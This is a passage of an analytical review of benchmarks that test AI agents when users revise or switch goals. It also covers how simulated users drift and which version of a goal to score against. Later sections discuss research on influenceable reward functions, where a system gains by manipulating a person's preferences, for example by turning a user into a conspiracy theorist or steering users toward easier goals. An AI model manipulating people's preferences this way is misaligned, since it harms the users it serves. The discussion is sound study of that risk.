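The school maths results are the most striking. Every model could solve nearly all the problems, but then lost between 16 and 22 points, which is far too much to be chance. The other columns are based on fewer problems. With 100 database queries, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about nine points, so Gemini's three-point loss there may be due to chance. Each software repair is worth two points, so GPT-5.5 completed three fewer repairs, Gemini completed one fewer, and DeepSeek completed the same number.

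Tack and colleagues mostly describe the losses as relative drops, which look large when the starting score is low. GPT-5.5 lost 18.5 points on school maths, or 18.7% of its original score. Mistral Large 3 lost only 12 points on web search, but that was 71% of its original score of 17%. Tack and colleagues write that the relative drops reach up to roughly 30%, which understates their results. Even without the software repairs, two models lost more than half of their web search score.

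Some of the failures may be due to confusing conversations rather than the agents' limitations. The checks cover the invented pieces, but a conversation assembled from sound pieces can still be confusing. For example, after a switch the user may say only "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count", leaving the agent to work out which earlier conditions still apply. Testing people on the same conversations would show how much of the loss in performance a careful reader could avoid.

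### The zeros on software repairs

Three models scored zero on software repairs once the goal changed. Tack and colleagues point to agents reaching their usage limits, rather than failing to follow the user, as the cause. Each agent could make 100 tool calls per turn, such as reading a file or running a test, and several agents, including GPT-5.1, used them all or ran out of time. Agents used fewer than 4% of their calls to run or change code, and the rest to search and read.

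The task switches seem to have caused this. GPT-5.1 completed 62% of the repairs when the user only revised details, and none when the user only switched tasks. In this setting, the user asks for a different change to the same software at each switch, so the agent may have started exploring again and never finished.

The call limit also differed between models. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 tended to hit the limit, so the experimenters gave them 200 calls per turn, and they scored 72% and 76%. DeepSeek's perfect retention and GPT-5.1's zero are therefore not comparable. Running every model with 200 calls would be a better test. The zeros are evidence that some agents managed a fixed budget badly, but only weak evidence about whether they understood the changed request.

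### Why switches do more damage than revisions

To separate the types of change, Tack and colleagues also ran conversations that included only some of the types. The figures below are for GPT-5.5, and each conversation had two changes of every type listed for it.

| Changes in the conversation | School maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, full request at once | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
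| Revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Revisions and switches | 84.5 | 68 | 54 | 80 |
| Reveals, revisions and switches | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Switches lowered performance much more than revisions did on school maths and database queries, but the two had about the same effect on web search. Mixing more types of change usually lowered performance further. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on database queries with all three types than with switches alone, but the samples were small, so this difference is probably noise.

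Conversation length doesn't explain the losses. GPT-5.1 scored 87.0% on school maths in four-turn conversations with one change of each type. When the experimenters padded these to seven turns by repeating messages, it scored 87.5%. When they used the three extra turns for more changes instead, its score fell to 82.0%.

A switch may be harder because the agent has to drop the old task but keep some of its details, whereas a revision replaces a single value. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 had to state the user's current goal at the end of each turn, and it was right 96% of the time with two revisions and 82% with two switches. Models also did worse when reveals or revisions followed a switch than when the switch came last. This fits the restaurant example, where the agent needs a detail from before the switch, a late correction to that detail, and a detail from after the switch.

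Reminding the agent of the goal helps, as we would expect if the problem is losing track of it. On database queries, the experimenters added a full statement of the current task and its details to every message after the first. In conversations with switches, this raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75%. A simpler reminder, which only told the agent to go back over the conversation and list the conditions, helped less. With either reminder, GPT-5.5 scored below 80% in every type of conversation, while it scored 80% when given the full request at once. The remaining five-point gap in conversations with switches is only five questions, but because every type fell short, the old material may still get in the way even when the agent knows exactly what the user wants.

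More thinking time made little difference to GPT-5.1, but training helped a small model, Qwen3-4B. After fewer than 50 steps of reinforcement learning on these conversations, its score on maths problems that change partway through rose from 64% to 76%, and its score on ordinary problems did not fall. However, the user's latest statement in these conversations is always correct, so an agent could learn to trust whatever the user said last. It would then go wrong when a user makes a mistake while correcting something.

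### A list of errands

An earlier benchmark, *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025), tests goal switches in customer service. It has 315 tasks for banks, airlines and shops, about half of them built from *τ²-Bench* templates. Each task gives the simulated customer one of five personalities and an ordered list of goals, which the agent never sees. For example, the customer may need to prove their identity, then review transactions, then dispute a charge. The customer moves to the next goal after four turns on the current one, after a helpful step towards solving it, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else.

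After the conversation, a language model finds the turns in the transcript where the goal shifted. It then measures how many turns the agent took after each shift to acknowledge the new goal, make a relevant tool call and achieve the goal. In the worked example, the customer's goal shifts at turn 10. The agent acknowledges this at turn 12, calls a relevant tool at turn 13 and achieves the goal at turn 15, so the three recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns.

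The three times help distinguish a slow agent from a fast one when both eventually succeed, but the headline "recovery rate" uses only the first. It counts a shift as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and never transfers the customer to a human. A shift therefore counts as recovered when the agent says "Of course, let's dispute that charge" and then does nothing, but not when the agent correctly transfers a request it has no tool for.

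In the October 2025 results on newly written airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of shifts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%, but Claude had the higher task success score, which gives partial credit (69.9% to 59.5%). In their summary, Rana and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered from only 48.6% and present this as a collapse. But their detailed results have no recovery figure for Gemini on those tasks because, according to a note, the credits for running it had run out. The summary also lists Claude's success score on the new retail tasks as 79.6%, but in the detailed results that is its score on the old retail tasks, and its score on the new ones is 61.6%.

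It's also unclear how many of the shifts change an earlier goal rather than add a new one. In the published sample run, the customer's first message is "Unlock my card, then file a dispute for an unauthorized charge." This message contains both goals on the list, and the agent plans for both before doing anything. In many of the other lists, too, later errands seem to follow earlier ones without changing them. An agent could do well on these tasks and still mishandle a user who changes their mind, such as a traveller who no longer wants the Friday flight.

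### Changes in the middle of the work

A correction causes more trouble when the agent has already acted on the earlier request. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 165 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop, a map and a forum. They ran each agent on an incomplete or mistaken request, counted its actions, then replayed the run and interrupted it 60% of the way through. The interruption added a requirement, corrected one or withdrew one. As in the work of Tack and colleagues, the final request matched the original task, so the existing checks still applied.

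Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models in this April 2026 study, completed more than half of the tasks within about 15 actions of a correction. Agents that never received the correction completed almost none. This shows that agents use corrections, but measuring how much a late correction hurts performance would require a comparison with an agent that received the right request at the start.

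In one of their cases, an agent can accept a correction without acting on it. A user comparing walking and driving times to a university adds partway through that the journey starts from Randyland, a museum. The agent may acknowledge this but leave the old starting point in the map's search box and report times for the wrong journey. Under the measure Rana and colleagues use, this would still count as a recovery.

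A changed goal is much easier to handle when the agent reads about the change before starting work. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents the same final requirements in several ways: stated once, repeated, spread over several messages, or reached by replacing or cancelling an earlier request. The agents saw the whole history before they wrote any code. Their average success rate was 78.8% when the requirements were stated once and 78.7% with the other histories.

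Wu and colleagues put more weight on a different result. In 35 of the 100 sets of runs where an agent succeeded with the plain statement, it failed with at least one of the four other histories. But each set gave the agent four more chances to fail, and it would sometimes fail even if it tried the same request again. Agents failed 19 times when the requirements were merely repeated and 8 times when an earlier request was replaced. These results, from only five underlying tasks, give little sign that revisions themselves are the difficulty.

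*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the best design for measuring the effect of a change during a task. A coding agent starts a task normally. At a chosen moment, the experimenters save everything, including the conversation, the files and the agent's tools, and restore it twice. They let one copy continue undisturbed and introduce a change in the other. Both copies contain any mistakes the agent had already made, so the comparison concerns what happens after the change. The benchmark has 120 such changes, each of which can be introduced at nine different moments, and the experimenters made sure that the agent could still succeed after every one.

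All 17 systems did worse with the change. In the October 2026 results, GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the unchanged copies and 25% of the changed ones, while Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62% and 18%. Late changes hurt the strongest systems most. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in both copies 20 percentage points less often when the change came near the end of the schedule than when it came near the beginning, presumably because there was more finished work to reconsider.

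A revised goal is only one of the benchmark's 12 types of change, all of which count equally, so the fall from 67% to 25% doesn't measure the effect of users changing their minds. Most of the other types concern the surroundings, such as a colleague editing the same file or a tool starting to require a different format. No system ever succeeded in both copies with two of the types, changed tools and outdated evidence. Part of the fall also comes from stricter marking, because the changed copy has to pass extra checks. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's code passed the original tests, but the run failed because the agent hadn't rechecked the current task information after its final edit and had edited more than it was allowed to.

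Huang and colleagues also tried to help five of the weaker systems by announcing the change, letting the agent refresh its view of the files and tools, and removing the conversation from before the change. Together, these steps raised the rate of success in both copies by 6 to 9 points. Telling the agent what was now true helped, as it had with the reminders on database queries, but for four of the five systems, removing the old conversation added more than either of the other steps.

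### Requests that depend on what the agent has built

In most of these tests, the change is scripted and happens whatever the agent does. If an agent in the restaurant example asked on the first turn whether the thirty bookings were final, the user would ignore the question and still correct the number four turns later. Rana and colleagues' simulated customers are slightly more responsive, because the agent's progress affects when they move on to the next errand, but the errands themselves are set in advance.

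When a goal change is scripted, every agent faces the same change, and the experimenter can choose when it comes, repeat it and compare the results with runs that have no change. This makes scripting a good way to test how well an agent follows a user whose goal changes. It can't test whether a better agent would have made the change unnecessary by asking a question earlier or showing a rough version before building the whole thing.

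*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent's work influence what the user says. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 programming tasks, each with two to eight stages. In one task, the agent adds a menu for creating connected shapes to a drawing program, and the user later wants the connecting lines to follow when someone drags a shape. After each response, the evaluator runs tests on the agent's code. If the lines already follow, the user skips that request. The user can also report broken features they already asked for, up to twice per stage.

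With the same final requirements, the 12 models completed an average of 40.3% of tasks when they received everything at once, 51.6% when the requests came in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported faults. GPT-6 Astra's completion rate rose from 59.0% to 68.9% and then 72.1%. These October 2026 results differ from the usual finding that agents do worse when they learn the goal gradually, as Laban and colleagues found with fragmented instructions. The staged requests were specific, and each one started another full round of work on the code. An agent given the whole list at once had only one round, so some of the gain may come from the extra work. Reporting faults also raised average token use per run by 47%.

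Another test of coding agents, *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), had the opposite result. Its simulated user imitates a terse senior developer who starts with a vague request and adds requirements one at a time. The simulated user can search the agent's files and look at the agent's changes before replying. On 75 tasks in June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 50.7% with full instructions and 26.7% with this user, while GPT-5.5 scored 48.0% and 24.7%.

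The two benchmarks use different tasks and mostly different models, so it's hard to say why they disagree. One likely reason is that their simulated users differ in how reliably they state requirements. FeatureLoop ties every request to a test, so the agent eventually hears about each missing feature, provided it gets through the stages. In *SWE-INTERACT*, a language model chooses what to mention. When Raghavendra and colleagues audited 287 failed runs, about 12% of the causes they recorded were requirements the user had never stated. A third were requirements the agent had heard and forgotten, and another third were ordinary programming mistakes. The user's personality mattered less. With a plainer user who gave requirements when asked, GPT-5.5 scored 29.3% instead of 25.3%, still far below its score with full instructions.

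A responsive user also lets researchers measure how much work an agent leaves for the person it serves. In FeatureLoop, GPT-6 Astra needed an average of 2.0 fault reports per task, and the weakest model, Hy3, needed 4.0. Meta's *SWE-Together* (2026), which rebuilds 109 tasks from recorded sessions with real programmers, similarly finds that stronger agents generally need fewer interventions. The disadvantage is that agents no longer have the same conversation. A weak agent gets more reports, and therefore more help, so its final score can overstate its ability. In FeatureLoop, though, the help was often not enough, and only 15.4% of failed stages became fully correct within two reports.

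But in both FeatureLoop and *SWE-INTERACT*, the agent's work affects only what the user says and when, while the final goal stays fixed. FeatureLoop's requirements only accumulate, so the user will want the connecting lines to follow the shapes however the menu turns out. A real user might try the menu, decide that the lines are a distraction and ask for a version without them. To test that automatically, the experimenters would need checks for a goal that didn't exist until the user saw the agent's first attempt.

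## Keeping the simulated user's goal state consistent

Suppose a simulated traveller asks for a Friday flight and, two turns later, asks for Saturday. If the experimenter scheduled this change, the agent should book Saturday. But the language model playing the traveller may have deviated from its instructions, in which case the answer key still requires Friday and an agent that books Saturday fails. The transcript can be identical in both cases, so to distinguish them the experimenter needs a separate record of what the traveller should want at each turn, called the goal state $g_t$.

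Unintended goal drift is a departure from the user's recorded goal state. When the goal is fixed, any change in what the user asks for is drift. When the design includes goal changes, a checker also has to know which changes are due, and a user who skips a scheduled change has drifted too.

### How often ordinary simulators stray

In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied simulated users whose goals were meant to stay fixed. They first read about 50 conversations in which two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, played the user. A third of the failures were confusion, such as asking to return two items when the instruction was to return one and exchange the other. Another 23% were contradictions, such as making up credit card details that the customer didn't have. Users also ended the conversation too early or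 not at all (21%), ran out of turns (12%), or fixated on one part of the goal (11%).

To measure this on a larger scale, they had GPT-4o split each goal into parts and Qwen-2.5-72B update the status of every part after each turn. For a flight booking, the parts might be an objective (book a flight), a requirement (add a checked bag), a preference (the cheapest fare), a fact about the user (lives in New York) and a policy on how to behave (reveal little about yourself). An objective or requirement counts as a success if the user completed it, or made a proper attempt that the agent or the system blocked. A preference counts as a success once the user expresses it. A fact or policy starts as a success, but becomes a failure for the rest of the conversation if the user contradicts it even once.

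In these July 2025 results, five models with ordinary prompts had average success rates between 61% and 91% on three sets of goals. The average gives the five categories equal weight, which hides a large difference between them. On the retail tasks from *τ-bench*, every model succeeded on at least 96% of objectives but on only 37 to 46% of policies, partly because one slip is enough to fail a policy. The tracker is also least reliable on policies, where human annotators agreed with it 73% of the time, compared with 86% for all parts.

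So these simulated users mostly asked for the right things, but not in the way they were supposed to. That does little harm if the answer key only checks the final order, but it's a bad sign for gradual disclosure, because "reveal this only when asked" is a rule about how to behave.

Showing the simulator its latest goal state before each reply raised the average score in 11 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5.4 points. However, Gemma-3-27B's score fell from 83.0% to 73.9% on a set of 150 harder goals written for the study. The two small models improved more with training. They first imitated conversations in which a larger model reasoned about its progress, then underwent reinforcement learning that rewarded staying aligned in each category. On the harder goals, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 61.3% to 75.4% and Llama-3.1-8B from 72.9% to 80.0%. Training mostly taught the simulators to complete their objectives,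 and was much less effective at keeping them in character. After training, Llama completed nearly all its objectives, but its consistency with facts about the user fell from 74% to 59%.

### Losing the place in a long list of instructions

*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur and colleagues, November 2026) presents a harder test with 500 workflows, each describing a series of travel bookings in about 930 words. The simulated user might have to try several hotels in order, then trains at 7 and 8, then a taxi if every train is full, then a restaurant at a time that depends on when they arrive. A script determines which bookings succeed, and the user learns the outcome only from the assistant. To pass, the user must make every request in the right order with the right details.

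With a plain prompt, the open model Qwen3-235B completed 72.6% of the workflows. Half of the errors in the others were drift. For example, one user tried Monday and then Friday, although the instructions said to try Tuesday next. Most of the other errors involved ending the conversation early. (A language model did this classification, and nobody compared it with human judgement.)

The experimenters then tried several ways of helping the user keep its place.

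| What the simulated user receives or keeps | Workflows completed |
|---|---|
| The instructions and the conversation | 72.6% |
| The instructions again at every turn | 64.2% |
| A free-text summary, the current task and the next action | 80.0% |
| A list of options tried and options left | 35.0% |
| A record of attempts and their outcomes, with reasoning about what to do next | 93.2% |

Repeating the instructions made things worse here, although it helped in Mehri and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps a long set of conditions doesn't help much when the simulated user isn't tracking its progress.

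The list of options did so badly because it left out whether the last attempt had worked. In half the runs, the user booked a taxi and then kept asking for the remaining car models. The best method adds both outcomes and reasoning, so the gap between 35.0% and 93.2% doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed. The method needs a capable model. It raised DeepSeek V3.1's score from 84.6% to 97.4%, but lowered the smaller Qwen3-32B's from 25.2% to 16.8%.

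The assistant's style mattered almost as much. With the plain prompt, the same user completed 62.8% of workflows when the assistant said only which task had succeeded or failed, and 92.8% when it repeated the details of each attempt. The second assistant was in effect keeping track of the attempts for the user. In a benchmark, a terse agent could therefore face a less reliable user than a chatty agent would, and lose points for that user's mistakes. With the full record, completion rates across five assistant styles varied less, from 90.6% to 96.0%.

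### Prompt, goal state or script

Designers who want the goal to change have three main ways of controlling it. The simplest is to write the rules into the user's prompt and let the language model apply them. In *AcCoRD*, for example, the prompt tags some preferences "only reveal if mentioned". A user simulated this way can respond to almost anything, including unexpected questions and compromises. But the conversation is the only record of when a preference became available, so someone has to read it to check whether the model followed the rules.

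A benchmark's final score may not show that the simulated user broke its instructions. Jain and Sandhu (2026) found in *UserProxyBench* that this happened in 24.4% of successful conversations, mostly because the user gave information before the agent asked. It had little effect on the agent's score, but agents made about one fewer tool call on average. In those conversations, the benchmark was testing an easier task than its designers intended. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, changing only the model that played the user moved the average score by 15.2 points. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a similar swap between two Claude models moved GPT-4o's success rate on retail tasks by nearly 9 points.

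A stricter method stores the goal state outside the conversation and updates it in a separate step. In the CoPref shopper of Saracay and colleagues, a parser, itself a language model call, picks out the questions, items and explanations in the agent's message and matches them to product features. The program then adds the preferences the rules allow, up to five per turn, and a language model writes the reply from the preferences formed so far. Unlike the model in *DiscoverLLM*, this one can't reveal preferences that haven't formed yet, because it doesn't see them. The experimenter also gets a log of every change and its cause. The drawback is that the shopper can form preferences only from what the parser recognises, even if the rest of the message was helpful.

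Scripted turns give the most control. When Tack and colleagues generate a revision from a template, the simulated user can't forget it, reveal it early or misstate the new value, but it also can't react to the agent's questions. For web search, they have a language model reword the message, which makes it sound more responsive, but the model may alter the content.

Where the experiment needs a user who reacts, an explicit goal state has a clear advantage over a prompt, provided the updates are accurate.

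### When the parser misreads the agent

Saracay and colleagues checked their parser against human labels on 50 clarifying questions taken from test conversations. They used a fairly generous standard, counting the parser as right on a question if it named at least one feature that the annotator also chose, or if both found no relevant feature. The parser was right 74% of the time.

The published rates imply that in 11 of the 13 errors, the parser found no relevant feature where the annotator found at least one. In those cases, the shopper would probably say "I don't know yet" to a question they could have answered. This makes good questions look less useful than they are, and may explain some of the accuracy agents lost when they had to ask for preferences.

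To see how such errors could add up, suppose an agent asks one question in each of five turns. Assume also that the parser has a 74% chance of reading each question correctly and that its errors are independent. The chance that it reads all five correctly is

$$0.74^5 \approx 0.22$$

or about 22%. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine questions, which would bring the figure down to 7%.

The independence assumption is only for illustration and is probably wrong. If the parser tends to misread particular features or phrasings, its errors will cluster in some conversations and more conversations will have none, up to 74% in the extreme case. The sample is also small. A result of 37 correct out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 60% to 84%, which would put the chance of five correct readings in a row anywhere from 8% to 42%.

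One misreading does not necessarily make the final goal state wrong. If the parser misses a question about colour, the agent can bring up colour again by repeating the question or describing a blue dress. A preference added by mistake is harder to undo, because CoPref's simulated shoppers never forget a preference once they have it.

That kind of mistake is more likely when the agent describes items. The parser classifies a description as matching a preference, contradicting it or not mentioning it, and it was right on 94% of 50 such judgements. It never missed relevant information, but it sometimes reported information that the description didn't contain. Saracay and colleagues give no accuracy for detecting explanations, the step that controls which credence preferences a shopper can form.

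They also tried removing most of the parsing by making agents put each question, item or explanation in a fixed format that named the catalogue features involved. Performance fell sharply because the agents invented feature names. An agent might write "color" when the catalogue's name was "perceived_colour_master_name", even though its question made sense in English. The format avoided the parser's errors, but results now depended on whether agents could remember database labels. Matching names more loosely might help, but giving agents the full list would tell them which features to ask about.

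### Checking the user's replies

*AcCoRD* keeps its rules in the prompt but uses a second model call to check each of the simulated user's replies before it is sent to the agent. The checker is given the user's full instructions and the conversation so far. If the reply breaks a rule, for example by accepting a hotel that violates a firm preference, the checker returns a description of the problem and the user model tries again, up to five times.

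*AcCoRD* also includes eight unit tests, each checking one behaviour, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied to replies from real runs. GPT-5.1, which plays the user in the main experiments, passed every applicable test on 94.4% of replies in shopping and 83.0% in travel. It was very good at withholding triggered preferences when the agent spoke only in general terms (99.7% and 95.7%), but much worse at revealing them when it should. When it offered a fallback, it did so too early 16% of the time in shopping and 12.5% in travel, which saves the agent from having to find out that the first choice is unavailable. In travel, it also failed to object to 22% of contradictions, such as an option that violated a preference it had already stated. *AcCoRD* doesn't compare these rates with the checker switched off, so the benefit of the extra calls is unknown.

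Published accuracy figures look more comparable than they are, because the units differ.

| Simulated user | Unit | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Saracay and colleagues, questions | One question from the agent | 74% |
| Saracay and colleagues, items | One feature of one item | 94% |
| *AcCoRD*, shopping | One reply, all applicable tests | 94.4% |
| *AcCoRD*, travel | One reply, all applicable tests | 83.0% |
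| Teja and colleagues, plain prompt | One whole workflow | 72.6% |

The 72.6% is arguably the most impressive of these, since it requires at least 11 correct steps in a row. Error rates can be very low when the simulated user's job is simple. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate apps and can ask the simulated user for help, a manual review found 4 wrong replies out of 312.

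*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* tested whether measures of simulated users detect ten planted faults, including a changed goal, missing constraints and a willingness to approve broken work. Three existing sets of measures detected six, five and six of the faults. Their combined scores were even higher for simulated users who approved broken work than for normal ones. A new set of measures detected all ten, but the same researchers chose the faults and designed the measures, so it may do less well on faults they didn't think of.

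*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulator with a ledger of sub-goals and a separate planner that chooses the aim of each message. A conversation is valid only if the user conveyed all the required information and stayed plausible, consistent and focused on the goal. Discarding invalid conversations keeps the simulated user's mistakes from counting against the agent. But if terse agents cause more drift, as they did in the travel workflows, they will lose more conversations, probably the longer and harder ones, and their scores may be too high.

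## Choosing which version of the goal to score against

When a simulated user's goal changes during a task, the experimenter has to choose which version to score against, even if the simulator records the user's wishes perfectly. The same work can score high against one version and low against another, and the choice can also change which of two agents looks better.

### Two agents and the same user

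Suppose a user asks for a garden design with four requirements, A, B, C and D. C is a step-free path for a wheelchair, and D is a lawn. Agent 1 shows a draft that replaces the lawn with gravel (D′) and adds a bench (E). The user likes both changes, so their goal becomes A, B, C, D′ and E. Agent 1's finished design has A, B, D′ and E, but it leaves out the path. Agent 2 works for an identical user and shows them nothing new. Its finished design has A, B, C and D.

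The planted goal is A, B, C, D′, E and F, where F is a pond that neither agent brought up.

| Standard | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial goal | 2 of 4 (50%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Each user's final goal | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Full planted goal | 4 of 6 (67%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

Agent 2 is ahead on the initial and final goals and behind on the planted one. It scores perfectly against the final goal partly because its user learned nothing from it. That user never saw gravel or a bench and so had only four requirements, while agent 1's user had five. If both designs were scored against those five requirements, agent 1 would lead by 80% to 60%.

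The reversal also depends on counting every requirement equally. If the wheelchair path counts three times as much as each other requirement, agent 2 leads on the planted goal too, by 62.5% to 50%.

The scores depend even more on which goal the experimenter planted. Suppose the planted goal had been A, B, C, D and F, so that seeing the draft had led the user to give up a lawn they would have enjoyed more. Agent 1 would then score 40% and agent 2 would score 80%, even though both conversations would be unchanged. Nobody reading the transcripts could tell whether agent 1 had helped the user discover a preference or had steered them into one.

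### What each standard needs, rewards and misses

An experimenter has at least six standards to choose from.

| Standard | What it needs | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial goal | A record of what the user wanted before the agent replied | Doing what the user first asked | Anything the user learned or changed later |
| Goal at each turn | A goal state, and a way to mark the work at every turn | Keeping up with the user | Whether the agent pushed the user towards an easier goal |
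| Final goal | The goal state at the end | Acting on the user's latest wishes | Requirements the user never discovered, and how the others arose |
| Full planted goal | A complete list written in advance | Finding what the user hasn't yet expressed | Good ideas that aren't on the list |
| User's own final choice | A user who can compare finished results | Work whose merits the user can see | Hidden faults, and options the user never saw |
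| Model judge's rating | A judge and a set of instructions | Whatever the judge favours | Mistakes the judge can't detect |

With pure disclosure, the first four standards are the same list, because the user's goal is complete from the start and never changes. They differ once the goal state changes, which it does by the earlier update rule $g_{t+1} = F(g_t, a_t; G)$. If $F$ does not depend on the agent's message $a_t$, every agent faces the same final goal, and scoring against it is fair. This is true of the scripted conversations of Tack and colleagues, whose last turn always restores the original problem. If $F$ depends on $a_t$, as it does in the garden example, the agent has some control over the standard it will be scored against.

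Scoring the work at every turn is the most demanding option, since it needs an answer key for each intermediate goal. It also discourages exploration. For example, an agent might send the same design twice, once before the user changes their mind and once after. If it scores 50% and then 80%, its average is 65%. The early draft lowers the agent's score even though that draft showed the user what they wanted.

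A planted goal can also record which preferences the user is flexible about and what fallback they would accept in place of an impossible wish. In the travel half of *AcCoRD*, an agent that misses a flexible preference still earns between 0.3 and 0.7 of a mark. In the shopping half, the designers started from a real product and invented an unavailable feature for the user to ask for first, so the fallback is in a sense the original goal. For each impossible wish in the travel half, they also added a decoy option that meets every other preference but fails the fallback. This makes it harder for an agent to succeed by luck without negotiating.

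The user's own choice, though it seems the most natural standard, can depend on which agent the user talked to. In the garden example, each user chooses between the two finished designs. Agent 1's user now has five requirements and picks agent 1's design because it meets four of them and the other meets three. Agent 2's user still has the original four requirements and picks agent 2's design. Saracay and colleagues avoid this problem by checking the shopper's choice against a hidden target, so their measure combines two standards.

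A choice also shows which result the user preferred, but not why. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how this can go wrong in training. If a model's better answers also promote a brand, people pick them for their quality, and training on those choices rewards the promotion too.

A model judge can check an agent's work against a known list of preferences or rate it without one. In *AcCoRD*'s shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 decides whether a purchase satisfies each preference on a list, for instance whether "midnight black" counts as black. A person with the list can find the judge's mistakes. In the travel tasks, exact checks on the data replace the model judge. When a judge rates how helpful the agent was or how satisfied the user seems, there is no list to check the rating against, so the rating becomes the standard.

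### Reward functions that change under influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this choice mathematically. Most methods for aligning AI with human preferences assume a single, fixed reward function, meaning a rule that scores what the system does. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, lets the rule change:

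$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ and $A$ are the states and actions, as before. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers everything that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score that a person in state $\theta$ would give to one step. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ allows an action to change the person as well as the world. For a simulated user, the goal state $g_t$ is part of $\theta_t$.

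A system that plans over $H$ steps tries to maximise a total such as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

but this means nothing until somebody says which $\theta$ to use. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best from the point of view of every cognitive state the person could reach.

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob ordinarily wants it never to do so, but if it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure scores −100, because the ordinary Bob judges it, and each later one scores +100. Over three or more steps, a system that maximizes the total of these scores does best by converting Bob and keeping him converted.

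Most people would object to this, but many would approve if the system instead coaxed Bob into exercise that he hates at first and later enjoys, even though the scores could be identical. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing only the story can make the influence seem desirable, so the mathematics alone can't always identify the right standard. The garden example has the same problem, since changing only the planted goal turned discovery into steering.

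They compare eight objectives, most of which differ only in whose judgement counts.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step, $\theta_t$ | The system gains by moving people into states where they are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, $\theta_H$ | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even over a single step |
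| Initial reward | The person's at the start, $\theta_0$ | The system resists later changes of mind, and can still influence the person |
| Natural shifts reward | What the person's would have been without the system | The system can't help people improve on that path, and may still push them off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\theta_t$, but only if the system leaves the person's development as it would have been | Very little may be allowed apart from doing nothing |
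| Myopic reward | $\theta_t$, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays off immediately, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | A state $\theta^*$ that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person in unwanted ways |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The flaw in the initial reward is the least obvious, since a system that optimizes only for the person's first wishes seems to have no incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he dislikes it. A system that optimizes for his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, though he rates every step of his life as a poet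 at −10.

Planning over a shorter or longer period doesn't solve the problem either. Influencing a person often lowers reward at first, and a system that plans further ahead has more time to make up for the loss, as with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in cases with a single irreversible change in the person, a long enough plan will always include the change if the average reward after it is higher than the best average without it. But planning only one step ahead can also cause harm. Clickbait gets an immediate reaction and erodes trust later, which a one-step plan doesn't take into account.

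ParetoUD (the last two letters stand for "unambiguously desirable") is their own attempt at a safe rule. A policy $\pi$ passes only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward expected from $\pi$, as judged from state $\theta$. Among the policies that pass, the rule discards any for which another is at least as good from every point of view and better from at least one. For Bob, the only remaining policy is to do nothing.

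*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) objects that doing nothing always qualifies under this rule, so the rule would often recommend it. This is slightly unfair, because the second step removes inaction whenever something else beats it. The garden example suggests a different weakness, which is that the rule may be too weak to pick a winner in ordinary tasks where almost any help is better than none. A user with no design has none of their requirements met, so both agents pass easily. Agent 2 wins by 100% to 50% from the initial point of view, and agent 1 wins by 80% to 60% from the later one, so neither beats the other from both.

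Kanwal and Tran propose limiting what a system may do based on people's preferences about how they change. One limit, reflective endorsement, depends on whether the person, as they are at the end, would reject what happened. On its own, this has the same flaw as the final reward, because a system could satisfy it by shaping the person who judges the outcome. They combine it with other limits, including one on manipulation, but present the whole proposal as a sketch that others would need to develop.

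The examples in Carroll and colleagues' paper are tiny and invented, and they assume that the system knows the person's reward functions exactly. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

### The same objectives inside a simulator

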